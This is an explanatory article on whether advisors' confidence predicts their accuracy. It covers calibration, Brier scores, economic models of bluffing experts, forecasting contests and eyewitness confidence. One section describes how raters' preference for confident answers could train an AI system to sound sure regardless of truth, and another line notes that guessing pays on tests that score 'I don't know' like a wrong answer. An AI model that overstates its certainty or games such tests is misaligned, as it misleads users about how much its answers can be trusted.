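# Advisor confidence as a cue for expertise, and how well it predicts accuracy

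## Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Advisor confidence is the certainty an advisor attaches to a claim. Physicians, lawyers, consultants and forecasters sell their judgment to people who know less than they do. These clients can tell immediately how sure an advisor sounds, but they usually have to act before finding out whether the advice was right. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have asked whether confidence is a good guide to how much an advisor knows, and what happens to listeners who rely on it. AI researchers now ask the same questions about AI systems, many of which learn from people who choose between answers without verifying them.

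Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how laypersons should evaluate the testimony of experts and decide which of two or more rivals is the most credible. When two doctors disagree, the patient could try to settle the medical question alone, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this approach extremely unpromising, since the doctors' training is assumed to give them a large advantage. The remaining option is to judge the doctors themselves by their qualifications, past results, interests or manner. Confidence is the easiest of these cues to observe, because it comes with the advice and the listener needs no records to read it, but an advisor can also adjust it more easily than the others.

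### Felt and expressed confidence

Felt confidence is how sure the advisor privately is. Expressed confidence is how sure the advisor claims or appears to be, and it can be higher or lower than felt confidence. Bang, Ershadmanesh and colleagues (2020), in *Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex*, give the examples of a politician who doubts a policy but defends it with great confidence to keep voters' faith, and an employee who is certain the manager is wrong but says so tentatively to avoid friction.

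Their experiment shows how an incentive can distort reported confidence even when nobody wants to deceive. Participants judged whether a field of dots was moving left or right, then reported their confidence on a scale from 1 to 6. A simulated partner did the same, and the judgment reported with higher confidence became the pair's decision. The partners were as accurate as the participant, but some usually reported high confidence and others low. A participant who always reported more confidence than the partner would override the partner even when the partner was right. The best policy was therefore to match the partner's average confidence, which meant reporting the same private feeling as a high number with one partner and a low number with another.

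Advisors express confidence as a number ("80%"), in words or through their manner. Strengtheners are phrases that signal certainty, such as "I'm sure", and weakeners are phrases that signal doubt, such as "maybe". A plain statement has neither, so the listener has to guess how confident the advisor is. An AI system's verbalized confidence is the certainty it states in an answer, in words or as a number. This is distinct from the probabilities the system computes internally, much as a doctor's "I'm sure" is distinct from how sure the doctor feels.

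### Accuracy, calibration and resolution

For claims that turn out true or false, accuracy is the share that prove right. For numerical estimates, it is closeness to the true value, which can be measured separately from confidence. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, give the example of a person who weighs 152 pounds. An advisor might guess 151 but claim to be only 30% sure of being within five pounds. If the question were instead how probable it is that the person weighs more than 150 pounds, the stated probability would itself be the answer, and "100%" would be more correct than "51%".

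Calibration is the match between an advisor's stated confidence and the share of their claims that prove right. If a well-calibrated advisor makes 100 claims with 70% confidence, about 70 of them are true. Calibration describes a set of claims, so one claim is rarely enough to judge it. An advisor who says 90% and turns out wrong may still be perfectly calibrated, because one in ten claims made at that level should be wrong. Researchers often plot calibration on a graph, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the proportion correct on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated advisor's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence.

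Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, overrating it relative to other people's, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. For a listener weighing advice, the important gap is between how sure the advisor is and how often the advisor is right. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, measure overconfidence as this gap, confidence minus accuracy. An advisor can be overconfident in this sense while judging fairly how he or she compares with rivals.

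Resolution, also called sensitivity, is how well differences in an advisor's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* that a person can have either resolution or calibration without the other. Someone who expects to get 75% of a memory test right, and does, is well calibrated overall but may have no idea which answers are wrong. Someone else might report 100% confidence on every correct answer and 60% on every wrong one. That person has perfect resolution but poor calibration, because about 60% of the answers given with 60% confidence should be right, and none are. A listener who had studied the second person's record could still make excellent use of the advice by looking elsewhere whenever the person reported 60% confidence.

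The gamma correlation is a common measure of resolution. It compares each right answer with each wrong one, leaving out pairs in which both got the same confidence. Gamma is the number of pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence, minus the number in which the wrong one did, divided by the total number of pairs compared. It is +1 when the right answer always got the higher confidence, 0 when neither tended to, and −1 when the wrong answer always did.

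Some of the advice literature uses "calibration" to mean something closer to resolution. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, describe good calibration as "being confident when right and unconfident when wrong". Sah and colleagues follow them. Their fictional advisor is about 30% sure on each of five occasions and wrong on all five, and they count this advisor as well calibrated. On the strict definition the advisor is overconfident, because about 30% of such claims should have come true.

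### Two advisors with the same record

Suppose Anna and Ben each make ten forecasts and each get seven right. Anna says she is 90% sure of every forecast, and Ben says he is 70% sure. They are equally accurate, but Ben is perfectly calibrated, while Anna's confidence is 20 percentage points higher than her accuracy.

The Brier score measures the difference. It is the average squared gap between each forecast's stated probability and its outcome, counted as 1 if the forecast came true and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Each of Anna's seven successes adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to her total and each of her three failures adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 2.50 and an average of 0.25. Each of Ben's successes adds more, 0.09, but each of his failures adds only 0.49, so his total is 2.10 and his average is 0.21.

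Neither has any resolution, because each gives the same number ten times and a listener can't tell which forecasts are more likely to be right. A third forecaster, Clara, also gets seven right, but she says 100% on four forecasts, which all come true, and 50% on the other six, three of which come true. Her average confidence is 70%, like Ben's, and she is calibrated at both levels. Her score is 0.15.

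| Advisor | Stated confidence | Right | Confidence minus accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% on all ten | 7 of 10 | +20 points | 0.25 |
| Ben | 70% on all ten | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Clara | 100% on four, 50% on six | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0.15 |

The score is also popular because advisors who want a good score do best to state the probability they believe. If a forecast really has a 70% chance of coming true, an advisor who states the probability *q* can expect a score of 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*², which simplifies to 0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)². This expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* is 0.7, and it rises with the square of the distance from 0.7. Stating 90% or 50% adds 0.04 to the expected score, and stating 100% adds 0.09.

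Brier worked at the United States Weather Bureau, where forecasters could improve their marks under older scoring schemes by predicting something other than what they expected. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed a score that gave them no reason to do so. His version adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, rain and no rain alike, and so runs from 0 to 2. On that scale Anna scores 0.50 and Ben 0.42, so readers comparing published Brier scores need to know which version each one uses. In Brier's own example, the mirror image of Ben's case, it rains on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another does best to say "30%" each time, for a score of 0.42.

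Measuring an advisor's accuracy or calibration requires a record of outcomes. A listener who hears Anna and Ben for the first time can judge them only by their stated confidence, 90% for Anna and 70% for Ben.

### The standard advice experiment

Psychologists mostly use one procedure to study what listeners do with those numbers. A participant estimates a quantity, receives an advisor's estimate, and then gives a revised one. In the study by Sah and colleagues, for example, participants saw head-and-shoulders photographs and estimated each person's weight by spreading probabilities over fourteen ten-pound bands from 90 to 230 pounds. They then read the advice, which named one band and a level of confidence, such as 65% confidence that the weight lay between 90 and 99 pounds. The experimenters had told them that the advisor had seen a full-body picture and so had better information. Participants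 then revised their estimates and could earn up to two lottery tickets per photograph, under a rule that rewarded accuracy and, like the Brier score, used squared probabilities.

The usual measure of influence is the weight of advice, the distance a person moves from the first estimate to the final one as a fraction of the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

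Suppose a participant first estimates 150 pounds, the advisor says 170, and the participant settles on 158. The participant has moved 8 of the 20 pounds toward the advisor's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.4. Ignoring the advice gives 0, adopting it fully gives 1, and averaging the two estimates gives 0.5.

The measure is undefined when the advisor agrees with the participant's first estimate, and in the form above, a participant who moves away from the advice, from 150 to 142, also scores 0.4. Averages can mislead too. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues point out in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* that people often choose between their own estimate and the advisor's instead of blending the two. If ten participants have a mean of 0.4, all ten may have moved two fifths of the way towards the advisor's estimate, or six may have kept their own while four took the advisor's.

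Many studies also ask participants to rate the advisor. Sah and colleagues averaged participants' agreement with six statements, including that the advisor was competent, reliable and likeable. Ratings and weight of advice can differ, since people may say they distrust an advisor who seems too confident and still shift their answer towards the advice.

Real advisors who are more confident are often more accurate, so recording their confidence doesn't show whether listeners respond to the confidence or to the quality of the advice. Sah and colleagues therefore invented their advisors and varied their confidence and accuracy independently. Confident advisors gave confidence ratings of 85% to 100%, and unconfident ones gave ratings of 25% to 35%. Within each group, some advisors were right about all five photographs and others were wrong about all five.

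### Two hypotheses about listeners

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had participants choose between fictional financial advisors. They gave the name "confidence heuristic" to a nearly effortless mental shortcut in which people assume that a more confident advisor is more knowledgeable and makes more correct judgments.

The rival account is the calibration hypothesis. According to Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, people presume that an advisor's confidence is justified until they see evidence of how it relates to the advisor's accuracy. They then credit the advisor whose confidence matched the results. Tenney and her colleagues tested this hypothesis with opposing witnesses to a car accident.

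The two accounts make the same prediction when listeners do not know whether the advisors were right, so an experiment that withholds feedback and finds that people prefer the more confident advisor supports both equally. Evidence that both advisors were right does little to distinguish the accounts, because an advisor who is always right is justified in being confident. The accounts make different predictions when the more confident advisor is more confident than their record justifies.

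| What the listener knows | Confidence heuristic predicts | Calibration hypothesis predicts |
|---|---|---|
| No outcomes | surer advisor preferred | surer advisor preferred |
| Both advisors right every time | surer advisor preferred | surer advisor preferred |
| Both advisors wrong every time | surer advisor preferred | less sure advisor preferred |
| Anna and Ben, each right seven times in ten | Anna preferred | Ben preferred |

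The strongest test of the calibration hypothesis is whether listeners first trust the more confident of two advisors with equal records, then trust that advisor less after both make the same mistake. The hypothesis requires the mistake to reduce the confident advisor's credibility more. A loss of credibility alone wouldn't support it, because listeners who care only about accuracy would also mark down an advisor for being wrong, but they would rate both advisors the same.

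This test addresses a strong form of the heuristic, in which people keep relying on confidence even when they can see the advisor's record. A weaker form, in which they rely on confidence when the record is missing or inconvenient to consult, is compatible with the calibration hypothesis. Sah and colleagues included that intermediate case in a second experiment, where some participants got feedback on the advisor for free, some got none, and some could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph.

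### How evaluators' choices train an AI system

Many AI systems are trained partly on the judgements of listeners in much the same position, through a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version at the AI company Anthropic. Paid raters conversed with a language model that gave two answers at each turn, and they picked the more helpful and honest one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, which they call a preference model, to score answers. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a rater would choose. Equal scores mean even odds, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being chosen. Finally, the language model produced answers, the reward model scored them,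 and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model towards answers with higher scores.

The evaluator judging the answers may be a person or an automated grader, usually another language model. Either way, the system learns to give the answers the evaluator rewards, which may not be the true ones. Bai and colleagues told their raters that lying is not helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. If such raters tend to pick the more confident of two answers, the reward model will learn to give confident answers higher scores, and training will push the system to sound confident whether or not it is right.

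## Models of when confidence is informative and when it is exaggerated

### What a listener can infer from certainty

When a listener knows nothing else about two advisors, picking the more confident one is reasonable as long as skilled advisors sound certain more often than unskilled ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the effect. Suppose that half of all advisors are skilled, and that skilled advisors sound certain 60% of the time and unskilled ones 20% of the time. Out of 100 advisors, 30 skilled and 10 unskilled ones sound certain, so hearing certainty raises the probability of skill from 50% to 75%. Of the 60 who sound unsure, 20 are skilled, so hearing doubt lowers the probability to 33%.

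The strength of the cue depends on the ratio between the rates at which skilled and unskilled advisors sound certain. Because skilled advisors sound certain three times as often, certainty triples the odds that an advisor is skilled, whatever the initial odds. If only one advisor in ten is skilled, certainty raises the probability of skill from 10% to 25%, so a listener who assumes a confident advisor is skilled will usually be wrong.

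Confidence becomes a weaker cue as unskilled advisors learn to imitate skilled ones. If unskilled advisors sound certain 40% of the time, 20 of the 50 join the 30 skilled advisors who sound certain, and the probability that a certain-sounding advisor is skilled falls to 60%. If they imitate fully and sound certain 60% of the time, that probability falls to 50%, which is what the listener believed before hearing any advice. A listener who hasn't noticed the change will still put it at 75%. The calculation assumes that listeners know the current rates, which few do. It also treats those rates as fixed, although advisors can choose how certain to sound.

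### When bluffing pays

Unskilled advisors have an obvious reason to imitate the confidence of skilled ones, so confidence stays informative only if it carries some penalty for the unskilled. The penalty usually proposed is damage to their reputation when a confident claim turns out wrong. People expect speakers to match their confidence to their evidence, according to *How online misinformation works* (2025), but a mismatch can hurt a speaker's reputation only if somebody notices it.

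Deterring exaggerated confidence can take frequent checking, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an advisor is right 70% of the time but claims to be certain. Sounding certain gains the advisor 1 unit, in fees or esteem, whether or not the claim is right. If a listener checks the claim and finds it wrong, the advisor loses 5 units. When listeners check a share *c* of claims, the advisor's expected loss per claim is 0.3 × *c* × 5, or 1.5*c*. The advisor gains on average from bluffing as long as this loss is less than 1, so listeners would have to check more than two thirds of claims to deter it, even though the penalty is five times the gain.

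Less accurate advisors are easier to deter from bluffing. An advisor who is right half the time stops bluffing once listeners check 40% of claims, while one who is right 90% of the time has no reason to stop, because the expected loss is at most 0.5, less than the gain from bluffing. If listeners check half of all claims, the 50% advisor stops bluffing and the 70% advisor still sounds certain. Certainty then indicates greater accuracy, even though the advisor who expresses it is exaggerating.

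This result assumes that advisors know how accurate they are. No amount of checking will deter an advisor who is right 70% of the time but believes it is 90%. The result also assumes a fixed penalty, although *How online misinformation works* reports that lies and honest mistakes damage a person's reputation to different degrees. If an advisor could pass off a bluff as an honest mistake and lose only 3, the expected loss would never exceed 0.9, and the advisor would gain by bluffing even if listeners checked everything.

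### Why experts who want to look well informed hold back information

In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) derive the penalty from what a rational listener would conclude about the expert. They assume that the listener checks every report against the outcome, yet experts in their model usually do not report what they know.

The model has an expert, such as a stock analyst, and an evaluator. The expert receives a private signal about something unknown, such as whether a share will rise. More able experts get more accurate signals, but in the basic version neither side knows how able this expert is. The expert then sends a message, which economists call cheap talk because sending it brings no direct reward or penalty. The evaluator later compares the message with the outcome and uses Bayes' rule to update the expert's reputation for ability, which is all the expert cares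 about.

In the simplest version there are two possible signals. Suppose an analyst's signals are right 70% of the time on average, and the public already gives a share an 80% chance of rising. If her signal points to a fall, the chance of a rise is still 63% by Bayes' rule. An evaluator who believes she is honest will think better of her if her prediction matches the outcome, so she should predict a rise. She would also predict a rise after a favourable signal, so her prediction carries no information and a rational evaluator ignores it. If the public had put the chance of a rise at 60%, an unfavourable signal would have lowered it to 39%, and she would have reported the signal honestly. With signals this accurate, honest reporting is possible only when the public puts the chance of a rise between 30% and 70%.

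An expert with two possible messages can lie only by saying the opposite of what she found, and a lie that large often would not improve her expected reputation. Most real reports can vary by degree. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when signals vary continuously, experts do not report with full honesty except under very special conditions, because some small distortion would nearly always improve their expected reputation.

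Suppose the public expects inflation of 2%, and an economist's private analysis points to 6%. She weighs the two equally, so her best estimate is 4%. If the evaluator assumes she is reporting the result of her analysis and judges her by how close it comes to actual inflation, she does better to report 4% than 6%. But an evaluator who expects this will read "4%" as meaning 6%, which gives the economist a reason to lower her report further. Precise reports therefore cannot keep their meaning, but a coarser message can. In a standard version of the model, with normally distributed beliefs, there is always an equilibrium in which she says only whether her analysis pointed above or below 2%, the evaluator interprets this correctly, and she has no reason to change her message. If she says "above", the listener learns that inflation will probably be higher than expected, but not how much higher.

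Ottaviani and Sørensen describe two exceptions in which experts can report honestly. In the first, the public has no prior expectation for experts to shade their reports towards. In the second, each signal is either exactly right or pure noise, so reporting anything other than the signal would certainly be wrong. Outside such cases, the person relying on the advice loses information. If the expert values each gain in reputation equally, she gains nothing on average, because a rational evaluator's expected opinion of her is the same as their initial one.

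In these examples the expert is too cautious. She can instead have an incentive to exaggerate if she knows her own ability and the evaluator expects her to report her best estimate rather than her raw signal. Suppose the public expects 2% inflation and two economists' analyses both point to 6%. The better economist gives her analysis three quarters of the weight and estimates 5%, while the weaker one gives hers half the weight and estimates 4%. Because better experts' estimates tend to be further from the public's, the weaker economist can look more able by reporting a number above 4%. If the evaluator expects raw signals, however, even experts who know their own ability move their reports towards the public expectation.

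Both distortions would mislead a naive listener, but a rational one allows for the expert's incentives. In equilibrium, the message is therefore imprecise but not systematically biased. The results also depend on the expert having no stake in the decision and receiving no direct payment for accuracy. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a suitable payment schedule could restore honesty if the parties could verify the message. Letting the listener select among experts may also help. In the model of *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), this can undo the incentive to follow the expected view.

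### Why experts do not admit ignorance

Sometimes the most useful thing an expert can say is "I don't know". In *I Don’t Know*, Backus and Little (2018) quote the basketball executive Daryl Morey on his job interview at the consultancy McKinsey. The interviewers told him that he wasn't certain enough in his opinions. When he said this was because he wasn't certain, they answered that clients were paying half a million dollars a year, so he had to be sure.

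Backus and Little model an expert who is either competent or incompetent and a problem that is either solvable or unsolvable. A competent expert learns whether the problem is solvable and, if so, the answer, while an incompetent expert learns neither. The decision-maker hears the expert's message, chooses a policy, and then judges the expert's competence. The expert wants to appear competent and may also care about the quality of the decision.

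Admissions of ignorance matter because they stop the decision-maker from committing too strongly to one answer. Suppose the right answer is either 1 or 0, and the decision-maker can choose any policy from 0 to 1. The payoff is 1 minus the squared distance between the policy and the right answer. If the answer is 1 with 60% probability, a policy of 0.6 has an expected payoff of 0.76. If a bluffing expert persuades the decision-maker to choose 1, the expected payoff is only 0.6.

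Whether experts admit ignorance depends on what the decision-maker finds out afterwards. The table shows the most that each kind of check can achieve when experts care only about their reputations.

| What the decision-maker finds out | Who admits ignorance | What the message reveals about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
| The right answer | Nobody | Something, diluted by guesses |
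| Whether the problem was solvable | Competent experts, and incompetent ones some of the time | Nothing |
| Both | Competent experts, and incompetent ones too if few enough problems are solvable | All the expert knows, if everyone is honest |

Checking the answer doesn't deter guessing. Suppose half of experts are competent and 40% of problems are solvable. Of 100 experts, 20 are competent and know the answer, 30 are competent but face an unsolvable problem, and 50 are incompetent. If all 80 without an answer said "I don't know", the decision-maker would put each one's chance of being competent at 37.5% (30 of 80). An expert who instead guessed the likelier answer would be right 60% of the time and would then look like one of the 20 who knew. A wrong guess would show only that the expert didn't know, so the decision-maker's estimate would still be 37.5%. Guessing therefore raises the expected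 estimate to 75% and can't do worse than honesty. Guessing is also the best policy for an AI system on a test that scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

Because every expert without an answer guesses, a right answer is weaker evidence of competence. In this example, it raises the decision-maker's belief that the expert is competent from 50% to 55% if it was the more likely answer, and to 64% if it was the less likely one. If all experts honestly admitted when they had no answer, a right answer would prove competence.

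Finding out whether a problem was solvable separates a competent expert without an answer from an incompetent one. Suppose the decision-maker learns this as well as the right answer. A competent expert facing an unsolvable problem knows that admitting ignorance will leave their reputation at 50%, while a confident answer would reduce it to zero. An incompetent expert doesn't know whether the problem is solvable. Admitting ignorance leaves their reputation at 50% if the problem is unsolvable, which happens 60% of the time, and at zero otherwise, for an expected reputation of 30%. A guess succeeds only if the problem is solvable (a 40% chance) and the guess is right (a 60% chance), for an expected reputation of 24%. Both experts therefore do better to admit that they don't know. If half of all problems were solvable and nothing else changed, an incompetent expert would expect 25% from admitting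 ignorance and 30% from guessing, so some would bluff.

When the decision-maker learns only whether the problem was solvable, experts who care only about reputation have no reason to reveal which answer is right. Even a very small concern for the decision gives them one. If half of experts are competent, the incompetent ones then always admit ignorance when at most a third of problems are solvable, half the time when half are, and never when two thirds or more are. The decision-maker can therefore be worse off when more problems are solvable. Just above one third, the harm from extra bluffing outweighs the benefit of competent experts knowing the answer more often.

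Backus and Little compare the solvability check to peer review in empirical economics, where referees typically ask whether a study's design could answer its question, but don't try to work out the answer themselves. Backus and Little suggest that organisations facing difficult questions may get more honest advice if the people managing their experts are experts too.

The finding that fact-checking does not support honesty depends on Backus and Little's requirement that experts with the same incentives behave in the same way. A competent expert without an answer is as tempted to guess as an incompetent one, so a wrong guess cannot count as special evidence of incompetence. Without this requirement, the decision-maker could treat every wrong guess as proof of incompetence. In the example, guessing would then yield an expected reputation of 60%, still better than the 37.5% from admitting ignorance.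 But if 90% of experts were competent, an admission would leave a reputation of 84%, and fact-checking could support honesty.

The failure also occurs only if experts care mainly about their reputations. In the example with no checks, experts would admit ignorance if they gave the quality of the decision about four times as much weight as their reputation. The solvability check helps only if competent experts are better than incompetent ones at recognising an unsolvable problem.

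### Why competing forecasters exaggerate

Advisors often compete for prizes, jobs or customers, as in Radzevick and Moore's experimental advice market. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, caring about one's reputation relative to rivals makes no difference if the experts' signals are independent given the truth and the experts' abilities, and each expert maximises an expected payoff that depends on everyone's ability. This result does not cover contests in which the expert with the best reputation takes the whole reward.

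Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model forecasters who are paid under a rule that, like the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities, but who also care about beating a rival. Such forecasters should typically exaggerate, moving their stated probabilities towards 0 or 1.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which only winning matters. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and her rival says 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports anything above 90%, she wins if the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to 80%. Exaggerating to 95% would worsen her expected Brier score only slightly, from 0.16 to about 0.18.

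The example assumes that she can predict her rival's report, which some real competitors try to do. In 2017, the data science platform Kaggle ran a contest to forecast a US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who created the winning model, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

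Witkowski and colleagues show that a forecasting contest can give forecasters a reason to exaggerate, however many forecasters and events it has. They also prove that no contest that picks its winner without any element of chance can always make honesty strictly the best policy. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores raise a forecaster's chance of winning. It removes the reason to exaggerate, but sometimes gives the prize to a less accurate forecaster. When there are many events and forecasters treat them as independent, a version that holds one lottery per event and rewards the forecaster with the most wins becomes almost certain to select the most accurate forecaster.

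Exaggeration can help the people who use the forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a later model by Lichtendahl and others in which forecasters share some public information and each also have some private information. In this model, a simple average of strategically exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Honest forecasts all draw on the same public information, so averaging them gives that information too much weight, and exaggeration partly corrects for this.

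Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that forecasters whose private beliefs are well calibrated can have records that look overconfident, because competition leads them to exaggerate. A decision-maker who knows how much they exaggerate can adjust their stated probabilities and remain well calibrated, but one who takes those probabilities at face value will look overconfident too.

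## How closely confidence tracks accuracy when both are measured

The link between confidence and accuracy can mean two things: that a person's more confident answers are right more often than their less confident ones, or that more confident people are right more often than less confident people. Psychologists have often called the link weak without separating these two meanings.

### Surer answers and surer people

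Suppose Dana makes half her claims at 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right. She makes the other half at 70% confidence and gets 50% right. Erik makes half his claims at 70% confidence and gets 80% of them right. He makes the other half at 50% confidence and gets 60% right. Both are right 20 percentage points more often when they are more confident, so a client who knows either one well can learn a lot from a change in that advisor's confidence.

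A client who knows neither advisor learns much less from their confidence. Together, the two are right on 70% of the claims they make at 90% confidence, 65% of those at 70% confidence, and 60% of those at 50% confidence. When both are as confident as they ever get, a client who picks the more confident one will pick Dana, who is right less often.

In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026) measured both general confidence and confidence in specific judgments in the same 503 people, recruited through the survey platform Lucid. Participants first chose between two descriptions for each of six blurred images, then estimated how many they had got right. The task was so hard that these estimates had no relation to the scores (r = −0.02), so a high estimate indicated a confident disposition rather than skill.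 Participants then read 20 news headlines, half of them false, said whether each was true, and rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 7.

The outcome was discernment, the gap between how often people believe true headlines and how often they believe false ones. The gap was about 10 percentage points wider when confidence in a particular judgment was one standard deviation higher (γ = −0.096, where the negative sign means less belief in false headlines relative to true ones), but about 7 points narrower when general confidence was one standard deviation higher (γ = 0.066). A plot that subtracts each participant's average confidence shows the same benefit of judgment-specific confidence, so differences in participants' overall confidence don't fully explain the pattern.

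People were about 9 percentage points more likely to recognise a true headline when their confidence was one standard deviation higher, but the model implies almost no difference for false headlines. People who believed a false headline were often as confident as those who recognised it was false.

Banerjee and colleagues then repeated the study with 498 people from another platform, Prolific. The effect of judgment-specific confidence was larger (γ = −0.133), and this time participants who were surer of their judgments also did better on false headlines. The effect of general confidence shrank to 0.016, not statistically distinguishable from zero. General confidence therefore did not predict higher accuracy in either sample, and it predicted lower accuracy only in the first.

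### Why early eyewitness studies found so little

Jurors have to judge a stranger's confidence without a record of that person's past accuracy. In a typical eyewitness experiment, participants watch a staged or filmed crime and later see a lineup. Each lineup contains one suspect and usually five or seven fillers, people who resemble the culprit but are known to be innocent. The suspect is the culprit in about half of the lineups and an innocent person who looks similar in the rest. The witness picks someone or rejects the lineup, then states a level of confidence. Because most witnesses make only one identification, these experiments compare different people, using each person's confidence in a particular judgment rather than their general self-assurance.

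Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, trace how confidence came to be seen as a poor guide to accuracy. Studies in the late 1970s mostly found correlations between 0 and 0.2. In 1995 Sporer and colleagues pooled 30 experiments and found a correlation of about 0.41 among witnesses who picked someone, the group that ends up testifying. Lawyers and psychologists still cited even this higher correlation as proof of a weak link. Georgia's Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that judges should stop inviting jurors to consider a witness's certainty, and New Jersey's jury instructions now describe confidence as a generally unreliable indicator of accuracy.

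A low correlation is compatible with perfect calibration, as Juslin, Olsson and Winman showed in 1996. If witnesses are perfectly calibrated, the average outcome at each level of confidence equals that level, so the covariance between confidence and outcome is simply the variance of confidence. The correlation then depends on only two things:

r = standard deviation of confidence ÷ √(*p*(1 − *p*))

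where *p* is the share of witnesses who are right. Suppose half of the witnesses say 60% and half say 80%, and all are perfectly calibrated. Then *p* is 0.7, the standard deviation of confidence is 0.1, and the correlation is only 0.22. If half say 40% and half say 100%, *p* is still 0.7, but the correlation is 0.65. Both groups describe their own reliability perfectly. The correlation is lower in the first case only because the witnesses' confidence varies less.

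Real data show the same thing. In an experiment by Brewer and Wells, the correlations between confidence and accuracy were 0.32 and 0.36 for the two people witnesses had to identify. Yet witnesses who were 0–20% confident were right 26.6% of the time, compared with 84.9% for those who were 90–100% confident. A court wants to know how likely a witness with a given level of confidence is to be right, which these percentages measure directly.

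### Accuracy at a properly run lineup

The 84.9% figure counts filler picks as errors. Police already know fillers are innocent, so those mistakes never reach a jury. Suppose that of 100 highly confident witnesses, 85 pick the culprit and 15 pick someone from a lineup that doesn't contain the culprit. If that lineup has six members and nobody stands out, one in six of the mistaken witnesses, or an average of 2.5, will pick the innocent suspect. Of the witnesses who pick a suspect, 85 out of 87.5, or 97%, are therefore right.

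Wixted and Wells recalculated the results of earlier experiments in this way. Across 15 experiments that used the same confidence scale, suspect identifications made with 90–100% confidence were right 97.1% of the time on average, and never less than 94.2% in any experiment. At 0–20% confidence the average was 63.7%, not far above the 50% that random picking would give. In three experiments included in the 1995 review, for which they also obtained the data, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged only 0.37, but accuracy rose from 61.4% at the lowest level of confidence to 97.0% at the highest.

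Most witness errors in a lineup are picks of fillers, people known to be innocent, so police can recognize these errors before anyone relies on them. Ordinary advice has no such check, so the figure that counts every mistake, including filler picks, is the closer comparison for a client listening to a doctor or a consultant. On that measure, witnesses in the 15 experiments were still almost perfectly calibrated on average.

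The 97% figure also depends on how often police put the culprit in the lineup. If only a quarter of lineups contained the culprit, and witnesses otherwise behaved as they did in the experiments, then by Bayes' rule accuracy would fall from 97% to about 92% at high confidence and from 64% to about 37% at low confidence.

Wixted and Wells limit their claim to what they call pristine conditions. Under these conditions, the lineup has only one suspect, who does not stand out, and the witness is warned that the culprit may be absent. The person running the lineup does not know who the suspect is and records the witness's confidence immediately.

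When the innocent suspect resembles the culprit more than the fillers do, high confidence is a much poorer guide to accuracy. In one experiment, researchers created the innocent suspect's photograph by slightly altering the culprit's, and highly confident identifications were right only about 70% of the time. In another, witnesses who gave the top confidence rating were right 100% of the time with fair lineups and 80% with unfair ones. The mistaken witnesses were sincerely confident because the innocent suspect shared the culprit's features and so looked familiar.

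### How confidence grows after the identification

A jury can learn little from even a well-run lineup if the witness's confidence changes before the trial. Wixted and Wells cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which someone praises the witness's choice by saying something like "Good, you identified the suspect". The praise raised the confidence of mistaken witnesses by about one standard deviation and that of accurate witnesses by less, so the two groups became harder to tell apart. It also changed how sure witnesses remembered being before they heard it, so asking them later to recall their original confidence doesn't solve the problem.

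In 1985 a jury convicted Ronald Cotton of rape, largely because Jennifer Thompson confidently identified him in court. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. When police first showed her photographs, Thompson had hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying "I think this is the guy". She grew more confident after police confirmed her choice, and in 2000 she wrote that she had been completely sure from the start.

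Lineup administrators can influence a witness's confidence without meaning to. Garrioch and Brimacombe told some administrators that a particular lineup member was the culprit, although the real culprit was absent. Witnesses who picked that member reported much more confidence when the administrator had been told this than when the administrator had no expectation. All of the administrators believed they had given no feedback, and 95% of witnesses believed they had received none.

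### The dispute over confident mistakes

Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence*, agree that a witness's low confidence at the first identification is a warning. They object to treating high confidence as near proof, and to how some researchers have used DNA exonerations. Wixted and Wells, for example, cited Garrett's own review when they wrote that witnesses had initially identified most of the misidentified exonerees with low confidence.

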